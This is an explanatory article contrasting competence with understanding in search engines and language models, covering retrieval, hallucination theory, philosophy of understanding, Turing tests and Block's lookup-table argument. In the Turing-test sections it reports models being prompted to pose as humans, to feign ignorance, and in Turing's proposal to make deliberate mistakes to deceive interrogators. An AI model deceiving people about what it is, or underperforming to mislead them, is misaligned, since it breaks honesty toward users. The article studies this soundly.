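# Competence without understanding in search engines and language models

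## How search engines and language models produce answers

Competence without understanding is the ability to get a task right without grasping what makes the answer right. The idea often comes up in arguments about search engines, which find documents, and language models, which are neural networks that write text. Both give useful answers, but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether either understands the questions, the sources or its own output. In this dispute, competence is judged only by results. Understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another. For example, a pharmacist who understands why two drugs clash can often work out what to do about a third drug that no leaflet mentions.

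Much of the disagreement depends on what search engines and language models compute, so this section follows one question through both. Suppose someone types, "Which painkillers are not safe with blood thinners?"

### Keyword search

A search engine does most of its work before anyone searches. Programs called crawlers visit public web pages, follow the links and record what they find in an index. Google compares its index to the one in the back of a book and says it has an entry for every word on every indexed page. It says the index contains hundreds of billions of pages and is well over 100 million gigabytes in size.

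An entry in a search engine's index is a word followed by the numbers of the pages that contain it. Harding University's *Introduction to Web Search Engines* gives a small example in which "cat" points to pages 2 and 5 and "dog" to pages 1, 5 and 6, so a search for both words returns page 5. The engine often ignores very common words such as "the" and "to" (stop words), and it may cut "eating" and "eats" back to "eat" so that a search for one also finds the other.

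After that treatment, the drug question becomes something like "painkiller safe blood thinner". The engine looks up the list of pages containing each word, keeps the pages that appear on every list, and ranks them. The question's meaning depends on the word "not", but this method either matches it like any other word or discards it as a stop word. Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* lists ranking factors such as meaning, relevance, quality and usability.

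The engine never looks up the drugs. A page that warns against a painkiller and a page that wrongly recommends it contain the same words, so both match. A quality score may lift a hospital's page above an anonymous forum post, which helps a lot in practice, but the score applies to the page and not the sentence the reader will act on. Pure word matching also misses any page that uses "analgesic" and "anticoagulant" where the searcher typed "painkiller" and "blood thinner".

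### Search with embeddings

Embeddings deal with the missing synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that stands for a text. A neural network computes it in such a way that texts people use similarly get similar lists. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, described a Google research system of this type, and its scoring rule is short:

$$f(x,z) = \text{Embed}_{\text{input}}(x)^{\top}\,\text{Embed}_{\text{doc}}(z)$$

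Here x is the query and z is a document. The rule multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. In an invented example with three-number embeddings, the drug question is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and a hospital leaflet on analgesics and anticoagulants is (0.8, 0.9, 0.0), so the leaflet scores 0.72 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.44. A page about thinning gloss paint, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), scores 0.34. The leaflet ranks higher even if it never contains the word "painkiller". The system computes the documents' lists in advance, so for each new question it only has to compute one more list and run a fast search for the highest scores. The retriever is the part of the system that does this scoring and ranking.

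Guu and colleagues trained a system to produce good embeddings by hiding words in sentences and having it fill the gaps with the help of documents it fetched. For the gap in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", a passage about the pyramidion on top is useful. Training raised a document's score whenever that document made the correct word more probable than the fetched documents did on average, and lowered it otherwise. This rewards documents for helping to fill gaps, and favors true documents only so far as they help more. A page of confidently stated but false claims about painkillers and blood thinners may well get an embedding close to those of the correct pages, because it covers the same topic.

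### Language models

A language model generates its own text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lin (2026) describes the process in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty. Once training ends, ordinary use does not change the weights.

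Given the drug question, the model outputs probabilities for the first token of a reply. A separate rule picks a token and adds it to the text, which becomes the model's new input. This repeats until the reply is complete. The rule may always pick the most probable token, or it may pick at random from the probable ones, in which case the same question can get different answers.

After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with a reply. Developers therefore train it further on example instructions with good responses, and then on human ratings of its output. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a detachable filter.

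A later kind of training uses problems with answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Developers rely heavily on this method for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how these models differ from others. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and counted 1. Drug questions suit this training less well, because a program can mark an answer against a list of known interactions, but the advice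 that a particular patient needs would be hard for it to mark.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People often dismiss all this with the remark that the model only predicts the next word. That is true of the output format, and it is true of the first training objective. It says surprisingly little beyond that. Anyone can rewrite a probability distribution over whole texts as a chain of next-word predictions:

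$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = p(w_1)\,p(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

Kalai and colleagues write that, from a purely statistical point of view, the fact that language models produce one word at a time matters no more than the fact that human speakers do too.

The term "next-word prediction" covers models with very different abilities. A trigram model, the dominant type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". It cannot match "her mind" to the first sentence and "his mind" to the second, so across the pair it is wrong at least half the time. Current language models also predict the next word, but they easily complete both sentences correctly.

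The training objective determines how a language model's predictions are scored, but not how the network produces them. A network completing "17 × 24 =" might have stored the answer or might carry out something like multiplication, and the penalty is the same either way as long as it produces 408. Finding out which a given network does requires testing, and the answer may differ from one topic to the next. The slogan that language models just predict the next word therefore doesn't show that they lack understanding, though refuting it wouldn't show that they have any.

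### Writing from documents

When the model has no documents to draw on, everything it writes about painkillers comes from its weights, which Lin describes as a lossy, biased compression of the training text. Nothing checks the finished sentence against a drug reference.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step to a language model. A retriever fetches documents for the question, the system adds them to the model's input, and the model predicts its reply token by token from that input. Lin cites a result in which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent on FreshQA, a test of up-to-date knowledge.

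In this basic form, though, the retrieved documents only shift the probabilities of the next token. The reply may well repeat the errors of a bad page, and it can still leave out a "not" when the page is good. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found claims in Google's written answers that the cited pages did not support.

### How a hallucination arises

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. The model produces it through the same steps as a correct answer. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

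When a user asks a language model for Einstein's birthday, nearly all the probability goes to the right tokens because the training text contains that date many times. For an obscure person, the model has still learned that a date belongs in that position and what dates look like, but the probability spreads over many dates. The selection rule picks one anyway, and the answer looks as confident as the one about Einstein.

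Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider a second task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors when half the statements are of each type. Any language model can double as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of errors the model generates then has a lower bound:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

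The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the sorter's error rate, and the fraction is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. A forecaster is miscalibrated, for example, if it rains on half the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the training text contains no information about a set of birthdays, sorting them is close to random guessing, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1.

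*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the hallucination rate should be close to the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in training. That fraction matters because it helps estimate how many facts the text missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model straight from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The paper found no such statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to recur, or on systematic matters like arithmetic. By this argument, there is little reason to worry about a drug interaction that thousands of pages describe, but more reason to worry about a rare drug that appears in a single case report.

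Frequency can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models a choice between two candidates, one that the prompt favours and one that merely occurs more often with that type of task in the training text. The common pairing then works as a shortcut because it usually goes with the right answer, though it doesn't make the answer right. On this account, a model choosing between two painkillers might lean towards the one that people mention most often for pain, even though the patient in the question takes a blood thinner that rules it out.

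Later training reduces hallucination without ending it, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the benchmarks used to evaluate models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who tune models for these scores end up favouring guesses. A peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature* (May 2026) reports that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models. Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though few people would want to use it.

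### From ranked lists to written answers

For decades, search engines returned a ranked list, and readers picked a page, judged who wrote it and compared it with another. Google now often places an AI Overview above the list, which is an answer that a version of its Gemini language model writes from retrieved pages, with links to them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7 percent of them. This average is a poor guide to other topics because half the queries were about sport. The rate was 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the others. For health queries it was 26.6 percent, though the sample included only 278 of them. The painkiller question is long, phrased as a question and about health, so it is much more likely to get a written answer than the 13.7 percent average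 suggests.

In May, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had over 1 billion. He has since told investors that Google is combining both with traditional Search in one experience, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent.

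So the comparing and judging that readers used to do now happens, if at all, inside a system that has not been shown to understand the subject. How does competence differ from understanding, when both can produce the same correct sentence about a drug? When is it good enough for a system to imitate the outward behaviour of someone who understands, whatever process lies behind it? What goes wrong when people confuse competence with understanding?

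## What understanding adds to competence

Two pharmacists who answer the painkiller question correctly are equally competent when judged by results, even if one has memorised a list of bad combinations and the other knows how each drug affects bleeding. Their competence may differ when a patient takes a drug that is not on the list.

Coping with the missing drug takes robust competence. *Why We Care About Understanding*, a draft philosophy paper (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), describes this as reliable success at a task in many different situations. A rough check is to compare results on familiar cases with results on unfamiliar or harder ones. A pharmacist who is right on 95 percent of common prescriptions and 92 percent of rare ones has robust competence. One who drops from 95 percent to 50 has only surface competence, which relies on cues that fail in unfamiliar cases. Competence can also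 be robust only within a certain range of cases. For example, a pharmacist who is reliable on doses for adults may be unreliable on doses for babies.

Understanding is the grasp of how a subject's parts depend on one another. It concerns how someone represents the subject rather than how often they succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. Someone can look out of the window and know that it is raining without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't, as believers in conspiracy theories often do. The philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that understanding neither requires this feeling nor follows from it.

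In the debate about machines, "competence" means doing a task well, so a garbled sentence counts against it. Linguists often use the word in nearly the opposite way. Noam Chomsky used it for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, which a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still has in full. He called actual speaking and listening "performance".

### Four accounts of understanding

Several philosophers hold that understanding a subject means grasping the connections within it. Queloz and Beckmann compare a new driver, who knows that a temperature gauge in the red means "pull over", with a mechanic. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate and that a faulty thermostat can block it. Some philosophers place these connections between a person's beliefs, which should fit together, and others place them in the world. A neat but false theory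 of engines would have many connections between beliefs but match few connections in the world.

On another account, given by de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it from an intelligible theory, and the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to people who have the skills to work with it. One test is whether they can see what typically follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who has mastered Kepler's laws of planetary motion can say straight away that a planet farther from the Sun takes longer to orbit it. De Regt and colleagues consider passing this test sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and they think it suits mainly the mathematical sciences.

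On the what-if account, understanding depends mainly on knowing what would have made things turn out differently. Grimm, in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, describes understanding as grasping what the difference between alternatives depends on. The mechanic grasps that the thermostat made the difference between the engine overheating and staying cool, and can therefore also say what a working thermostat would have changed.

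The fourth account comes largely from computer science. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has defended a version of it. Queloz and Beckmann give the standard condition for a model M to compress a set of observations D:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

L is length in bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to store the model, and the second is the number needed to store whatever the model does not determine, such as starting positions and exceptions. Recording whether it rained in each hour takes 24 bits a day. If a day's rain comes in one unbroken six-hour band, 5 bits are enough to give the starting hour, and the rule about bands needs storing only once.

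Compression and prediction go together because data that can be predicted doesn't have to be stored. Pretraining a language model in effect reduces the number of bits needed to encode its training text. Some AI researchers therefore expect good next-word prediction to lead to understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective story, in which a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot to predict the culprit's name.

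None of these accounts requires a body or a life among other people, though some philosophers do. Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about answering questions by rule alone, is a famous argument that running a program is not enough for understanding.

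### Testing the accounts on the same cases

The accounts are easier to compare using particular cases. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Kepler condensed the records into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann compare these laws with a shorthand copy of Brahe's catalogue made by an imaginary stenographer. The laws and the shorthand copy are both much shorter than the original catalogue.

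| Case | Connections | Explanation | What-if questions | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | Only about changed numbers | Yes |
| Student who memorised past papers | No | Only recited ones | No | No |
| Craftsman who cannot explain his work | Yes, if the grasp can be tacit | No | Yes, shown in his work | Yes |
| Kepler's laws | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Shorthand copy of Brahe | No | No | No | Yes, of the notation |

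A student who memorises answers has to store each one in full and cannot answer a new question. The student can still get full marks if the examiners reuse old questions, which is why good exams include problems nobody has seen.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as a cognitive system's possession of a mental model that mirrors the structure of a subject and helps to predict and compress its data. The calculator is a difficult case for this definition. An eight-digit calculator can add any of about 10 million billion pairs of numbers with a small circuit and no stored table. That is enormous compression, and it is reliable across the whole range, yet hardly anyone would say that the calculator understands addition. The definition seems to exclude the calculator mainly through the words "cognitive" and "mental". The alternative is to grant it a very narrow understanding. Queloz and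 Beckmann come close to granting this to programs that make .zip files, which find repeated strings and so can make shallow predictions about what comes next.

A joiner who allows for the way a damp board will shrink but can't say how he judges it is a problem for the explanation account. Queloz and Beckmann would credit him with a tacit model, because he can cope with new boards without storing every board he has ever cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that people might grasp causes directly by handling things. Still, some of his success may come from steady hands. A fair test would be to give him an unfamiliar wood and see whether he changes his method before anything goes wrong.

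Kepler's laws only partly satisfy the explanation account because they describe how the planets move but not why. Newton explained the motion with gravity, and his laws also covered moons and comets. The shorthand copy shows that compression alone isn't enough for understanding. It exploits regularities in Brahe's notation, so no one can use it to predict where Venus will be next month. A language model might compress its training text by capturing patterns in the wording, patterns in the subject matter, or both.

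### Dennett on competence without comprehension

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces complex and efficient organisms without understanding anything. Before Turing, computers were people who calculated for a living, and they had to understand mathematics. Turing realised that a machine could do their work as a series of mechanical steps, without knowing what arithmetic is.

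Dennett (2018) later argued in *Comment to Clatterbuck* that comprehension is "almost always optional" in nature and, where it appears, "partial and variable", even in humans. He gives the example of a rat that learns from a single bad experience to avoid a smell. The rat seems to have a model of what is dangerous, but it is easy to trick because it relies so heavily on the smell. Dennett describes the mechanism as a simple substitute for a more comprehending model.

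Dennett applied the same idea to language. Children use words before they understand them, and adults keep adjusting their meanings to match other people's, mostly without noticing. A speaker who fully understands every word is an ideal that real speakers only approximate. In his view, people come to understand language by using it and don't need to understand it before they start.

If comprehension comes in degrees, whether a language model understands drug interactions is partly a question of how much it understands and over what range. The India Forum's *Broad and Shallow AI* (2022) called models like GPT-3, released in 2020, examples of Dennett's "competence without comprehension". According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of his 2017 book, Dennett expected computers to become more competent but doubted that they would soon comprehend, because they lacked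 autonomy and social practices. Better test scores since then don't show that models have gained either. However, in Dennett's account of language, people learn to understand words by first using them without understanding. If that is right, starting out the same way doesn't by itself rule out understanding in a machine.

### Understanding as practical mastery

Some philosophers would drop the contrast between competence and understanding. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Robert Brandom argued in 2009 that understanding is just practical mastery. On his view, a mathematics student should practise the steps until the inferences come reliably, rather than wait for an "inner light". Philipp Koralus wrote in 2022 that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in both people and AI.

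This view is easy to test, since nobody has to look for a hidden state behind the performance. Queloz and Beckmann object that it conflates behaviour with how a mind is organised. Two students with identical marks may have learned in different ways, and the difference affects how they handle the next problem. Brandom could reply that mastery includes being able to solve the next problem, so the student who fails it never had mastery.

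The reply works if mastery means robust competence across a wide range of inferences, but it doesn't explain why one student's competence is robust and the other's is not. Saying that a student sees how the quantities depend on one another gives a reason to expect her to keep succeeding, while saying that she has mastered the material only restates that she succeeds. Someone choosing a pharmacist can use such a reason well before seeing the pharmacist's results. People disagree about whether users of AI systems could do without it.

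### Understanding as a stand-in for a track record

Queloz and Beckmann start from this practical use. They propose that the concept of understanding serves as a proxy for robust competence, which means that people check for understanding because robust competence is harder to check. The argument has five premises:

1. People depend on others for work they can't do themselves, so they need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. In both cases they are looking for robust competence.
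2. A track record is a poor guide to it. It is costly to collect, it covers only some of what a person can do (often under routine conditions), and fragile success can look solid.
3. A mental model of how a subject fits together supports robust competence, because the relations in it still hold when the details of a case change.
4. A short conversation can show whether someone has such a model. One can ask for an explanation, pose a what-if question or set a hard problem.
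5. It is difficult to do well on all of these consistently without the model.

The claim that the concept arose for this purpose is a guess about history, but the claim that it serves the purpose now doesn't depend on that guess. The second claim also fits how people behave. Patients question a surgeon for ten minutes and don't audit a thousand operations. It is also plausible that models lead to robust competence, though they are not the only route to it. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Achilles, whose success in battle owes more to strength and reflexes than to any theory of combat, so a test for understanding would undervalue him.

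The point about track records is weaker for software, because a developer can test a language model on ten thousand drug questions overnight, which no hospital could do with a doctor. The record is still incomplete, since the test questions may resemble the training text more closely than the next patient's case does. But it is much easier to collect, so there is less need to rely on understanding as a substitute.

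How hard it is to fake the signs of understanding matters most for machines. Queloz and Beckmann are careful to say that the signs work because faking them is hard "at least for human agents". People have limited memories, so a student who wants to explain a hundred different problems will usually find it easier to learn the principle than to memorise a hundred explanations. The same principle then helps the student solve the problems, so in people the ability to explain and the ability to solve tend to develop together.

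A language model's training text contains a vast number of explanations written by people, and the model could learn to reproduce them well without gaining the abilities that usually go with them. A good explanation would then be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people who understand a topic can explain it well, and only one in ten of those who don't can. If half of a group understand the topic, a good explanation raises the chance that the speaker understands it from 50 to 90 percent. If eight in ten systems without understanding could also explain it well, and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance would rise only to 53 percent.

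Explanation is a much weaker proxy for understanding in such a system if it is the only test. Researchers use the term "potemkins" for cases a model gets wrong even though it passed the questions that would prove understanding in a person. The test can also miss understanding that is present. Queloz and Beckmann describe "opaque understanding", in which a system predicts very accurately from a model too complicated for anyone to state or teach. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this group, all of which would fail a test that required a neat explanation.

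Hard new problems and what-if questions are more reliable tests than explanations, because they require the system to do something and not just describe it. They also come closer to testing robust competence directly, so they save less effort. Explanations may still be useful if someone first measures how well a good explanation predicts success on new cases for the system in question. A high correlation in medical students doesn't show that the correlation is also high in a chatbot.

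### What failures show

People also use the proxy in reverse, taking erratic failure as a sign that understanding is missing. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) calls brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, a key indicator of a lack of understanding. The paper first makes this point about older systems for tasks like face recognition and translation, but adds that the best language models of the time were still brittle.

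BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored close to humans on a test of matching statements to arguments. One question gave it an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, with the case of a person who stole a car at 17, and asked whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right option regardless of the argument. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

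BERT's collapse is strong evidence because the researchers removed only the shortcut and left the reasoning task in place. Brittle performance is evidence against understanding only when understanding would have been enough to solve the failed cases. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is weak evidence about its grasp of counting, because it received the word in chunks. The kind of error matters too. Queloz and Beckmann count patterned errors as a sign of understanding and erratic ones as a sign against it. For example, someone who believes that planets move in perfect circles will make wrong predictions, but the errors will follow from that belief.

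The inference also needs an account of what is missing. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey offers neither its own definition of understanding nor a way to evaluate it. They describe human understanding, which they think rests on concepts, meaning internal models of causes that let people generalise from little data, reason about what might have been and test their ideas by acting. This is close to the connection and what-if accounts, but a system could lack this kind of understanding and still have another kind.

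Their position is also awkwardly asymmetric. Failure on altered tests counts against understanding, but success counts for little, because they think very large models may pass any test by using statistical patterns too subtle for humans to notice. If so, no set of answers could show that a machine understands. Mitchell and Krakauer accept much of this and call for methods that examine the mechanisms inside the systems. They also ask whether the patterns would still count as "shortcuts" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. For robust competence, at least, they wouldn't, because a shortcut is a cue that fails when the cases change.

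Researchers were about evenly split when Mitchell and Krakauer wrote. In a 2022 survey of 480 people working on language processing, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) still describe an impasse between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching". They propose that language models build their own form of understanding from text, and that researchers should study its logic before listing the human traits it resembles.

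## Thought experiments about imitation without understanding

The dispute over whether machines understand language or only match patterns is much older than language models. Since 1950, philosophers and computer scientists have imagined machines, and more recently an octopus, that answer as a person would, and have argued about whether they would understand what they say.

### Turing's imitation game

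In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

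Turing argued for judging a machine by its answers to typed questions. Such questions can cover almost any field, from poetry to chess, while hiding looks and voice, which have nothing to do with thinking. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people go by what others say and do. In a viva voce, or oral exam, examiners question a student to find out whether he really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". If a machine kept giving satisfactory answers to questions like these, it would be inconsistent to credit the student with understanding but not the machine.

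In Turing's invented viva, an examiner questions a witness about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the witness answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one. These what-if questions are harder to prepare for than a request to recite the poem.

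Turing's critics attacked the step about other people. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, and that people avoid the problem by following a "polite convention that everyone thinks". This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but the convention doesn't rest on behaviour alone. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that people credit dogs and apes with minds partly because these animals are made of similar stuff to us. A machine isn't, so its answers are the only evidence that it has a mind.

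Turing accepted that a machine might think in a very different way from a person and lose the imitation game as a result. A machine could also win while giving wrong answers. In one of his sample exchanges, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The game rewards resemblance to a person even when that means being wrong, which is undesirable in a calculator or a drug reference.

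### Turing tests with language models

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Organisers of later contests took this as the pass mark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that it was only a forecast, and that Turing compared the machine's results with those of a game in which the interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman. The misreading contributed to reports that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test.

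Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known Turing tests of language models. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the three-player version, in which a judge chats with two hidden participants at once. The table compares their results, as Temtsin and colleagues report them, with those of two other experiments.

| Design | Model | Judges who identified it correctly |
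|---|---|---|
| Two players, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 46% of 100 games |
| Three players, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 24% of 147 games; 31% of 107 with students |
| Three players, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with a persona | 41% |
| Three players, no time limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% of 37 games |
| Games in Finnish | A language model | 47% of 36 games (44% wrong, 8% undecided) |

Judges facing a perfect imitator would be right 50 percent of the time. These judges were right 24 percent of the time, so they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in about three games out of four. It matched their idea of a person better than people did. In the five-minute games, GPT-4.5 was judged human more than half the time only when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The prompt in the two-player test said that the character was bad at maths and didn't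 know much. Telling a model to act less knowledgeable may help it in this game, but would make it worse at almost any other task.

Temtsin and colleagues ran the games without a time limit and tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. They recruited people at a New Zealand university, kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine games, and ran 37 games between a man and a woman for comparison. The model clearly failed by Turing's comparison, because interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games but correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37.

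Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, since their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine. Their own data give this little support, because game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, and prompted it to answer formally in no more than two sentences. The choice of model and prompt could explain the result at least as well. GPT-5 still beat the 50 percent mark in 15-minute games, though by less than GPT-4.5 had in five-minute games.

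The Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested the expectation that imitation would be harder in a less common language and culture. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model met the researchers' preregistered criterion. The result is imprecise because there were so few games. Right answers exceeded wrong ones by 3 percent of games, but the data are compatible with a difference from about minus 30 to plus 36 percent.

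All of this is evidence only about imitation, and some of it is evidence about the judges. Temtsin and colleagues cite an earlier game in which ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, did better than chatbots built on language models. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how simple ELIZA is. It looks for key words and ranks them, so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets one of its stock replies about fathers. If it finds no key word, it may return to something the user said earlier. A version takes about two hundred lines of code. Even so, the secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

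### Block's table of conversations

ELIZA shows only that judges are gullible, and a defender of Turing could ask for better judges. The philosopher Ned Block therefore removed the judge. He took the behavioural view in its strongest form, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, and argued against it as follows:

1. If this view is right, anything that can reply sensibly in every possible typed conversation is intelligent.
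2. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a team could in principle list all those in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A very simple machine could use the list to reply sensibly to anything.
4. The machine would have no intelligence of its own, because the team thought of every reply.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

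The machine, which Block says "has the intelligence of a toaster", works by lookup. When someone types a sentence, it finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the person answers, it keeps only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and prints the next line from one of them. Block suggests that the team could write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. If someone then asks about painkillers and blood thinners, the answer, already on the tape, will be as good as Aunt Bertha's knowledge of drugs.

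Block argues that a machine built by engineers could still be intelligent in its own right if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, as people are even though their parents produced them. The table doesn't qualify because it only repeats replies that people wrote in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant but is no evidence of his own skill. Language models differ from the table in this respect, because nobody wrote their replies in advance.

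*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its ignorance of recent news is one obvious candidate, since a table made last year contains nothing about this year's events. Block answers that a castaway who had missed 25 years of news could still be intelligent. A complete table would also cover conversations in which someone tells the machine the news. If the machine's behaviour does reveal a lack of intelligence, it probably does so only after the hour of conversation that the table covers, and Block notes that people can't keep up a conversation forever either.

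The commonest objection is that the table is impossibly big. Block uses an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is merely conceivable will do as a counterexample.

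The table's size matters for real systems, though. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain anything close to the whole table. It has to use the same weights for a vast range of conversations, most of which nobody has had before. That can work only if the model exploits what the conversations have in common, which gives some support to the idea that compression brings a system closer to understanding.

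Some researchers would therefore amend the definition, so that intelligence means replying sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to produce what that person would have typed. It needs no table, and its work doesn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. This is much less obvious than his claim that the table isn't intelligent, since a complete simulation of a person would include everything that goes on in the person's brain.

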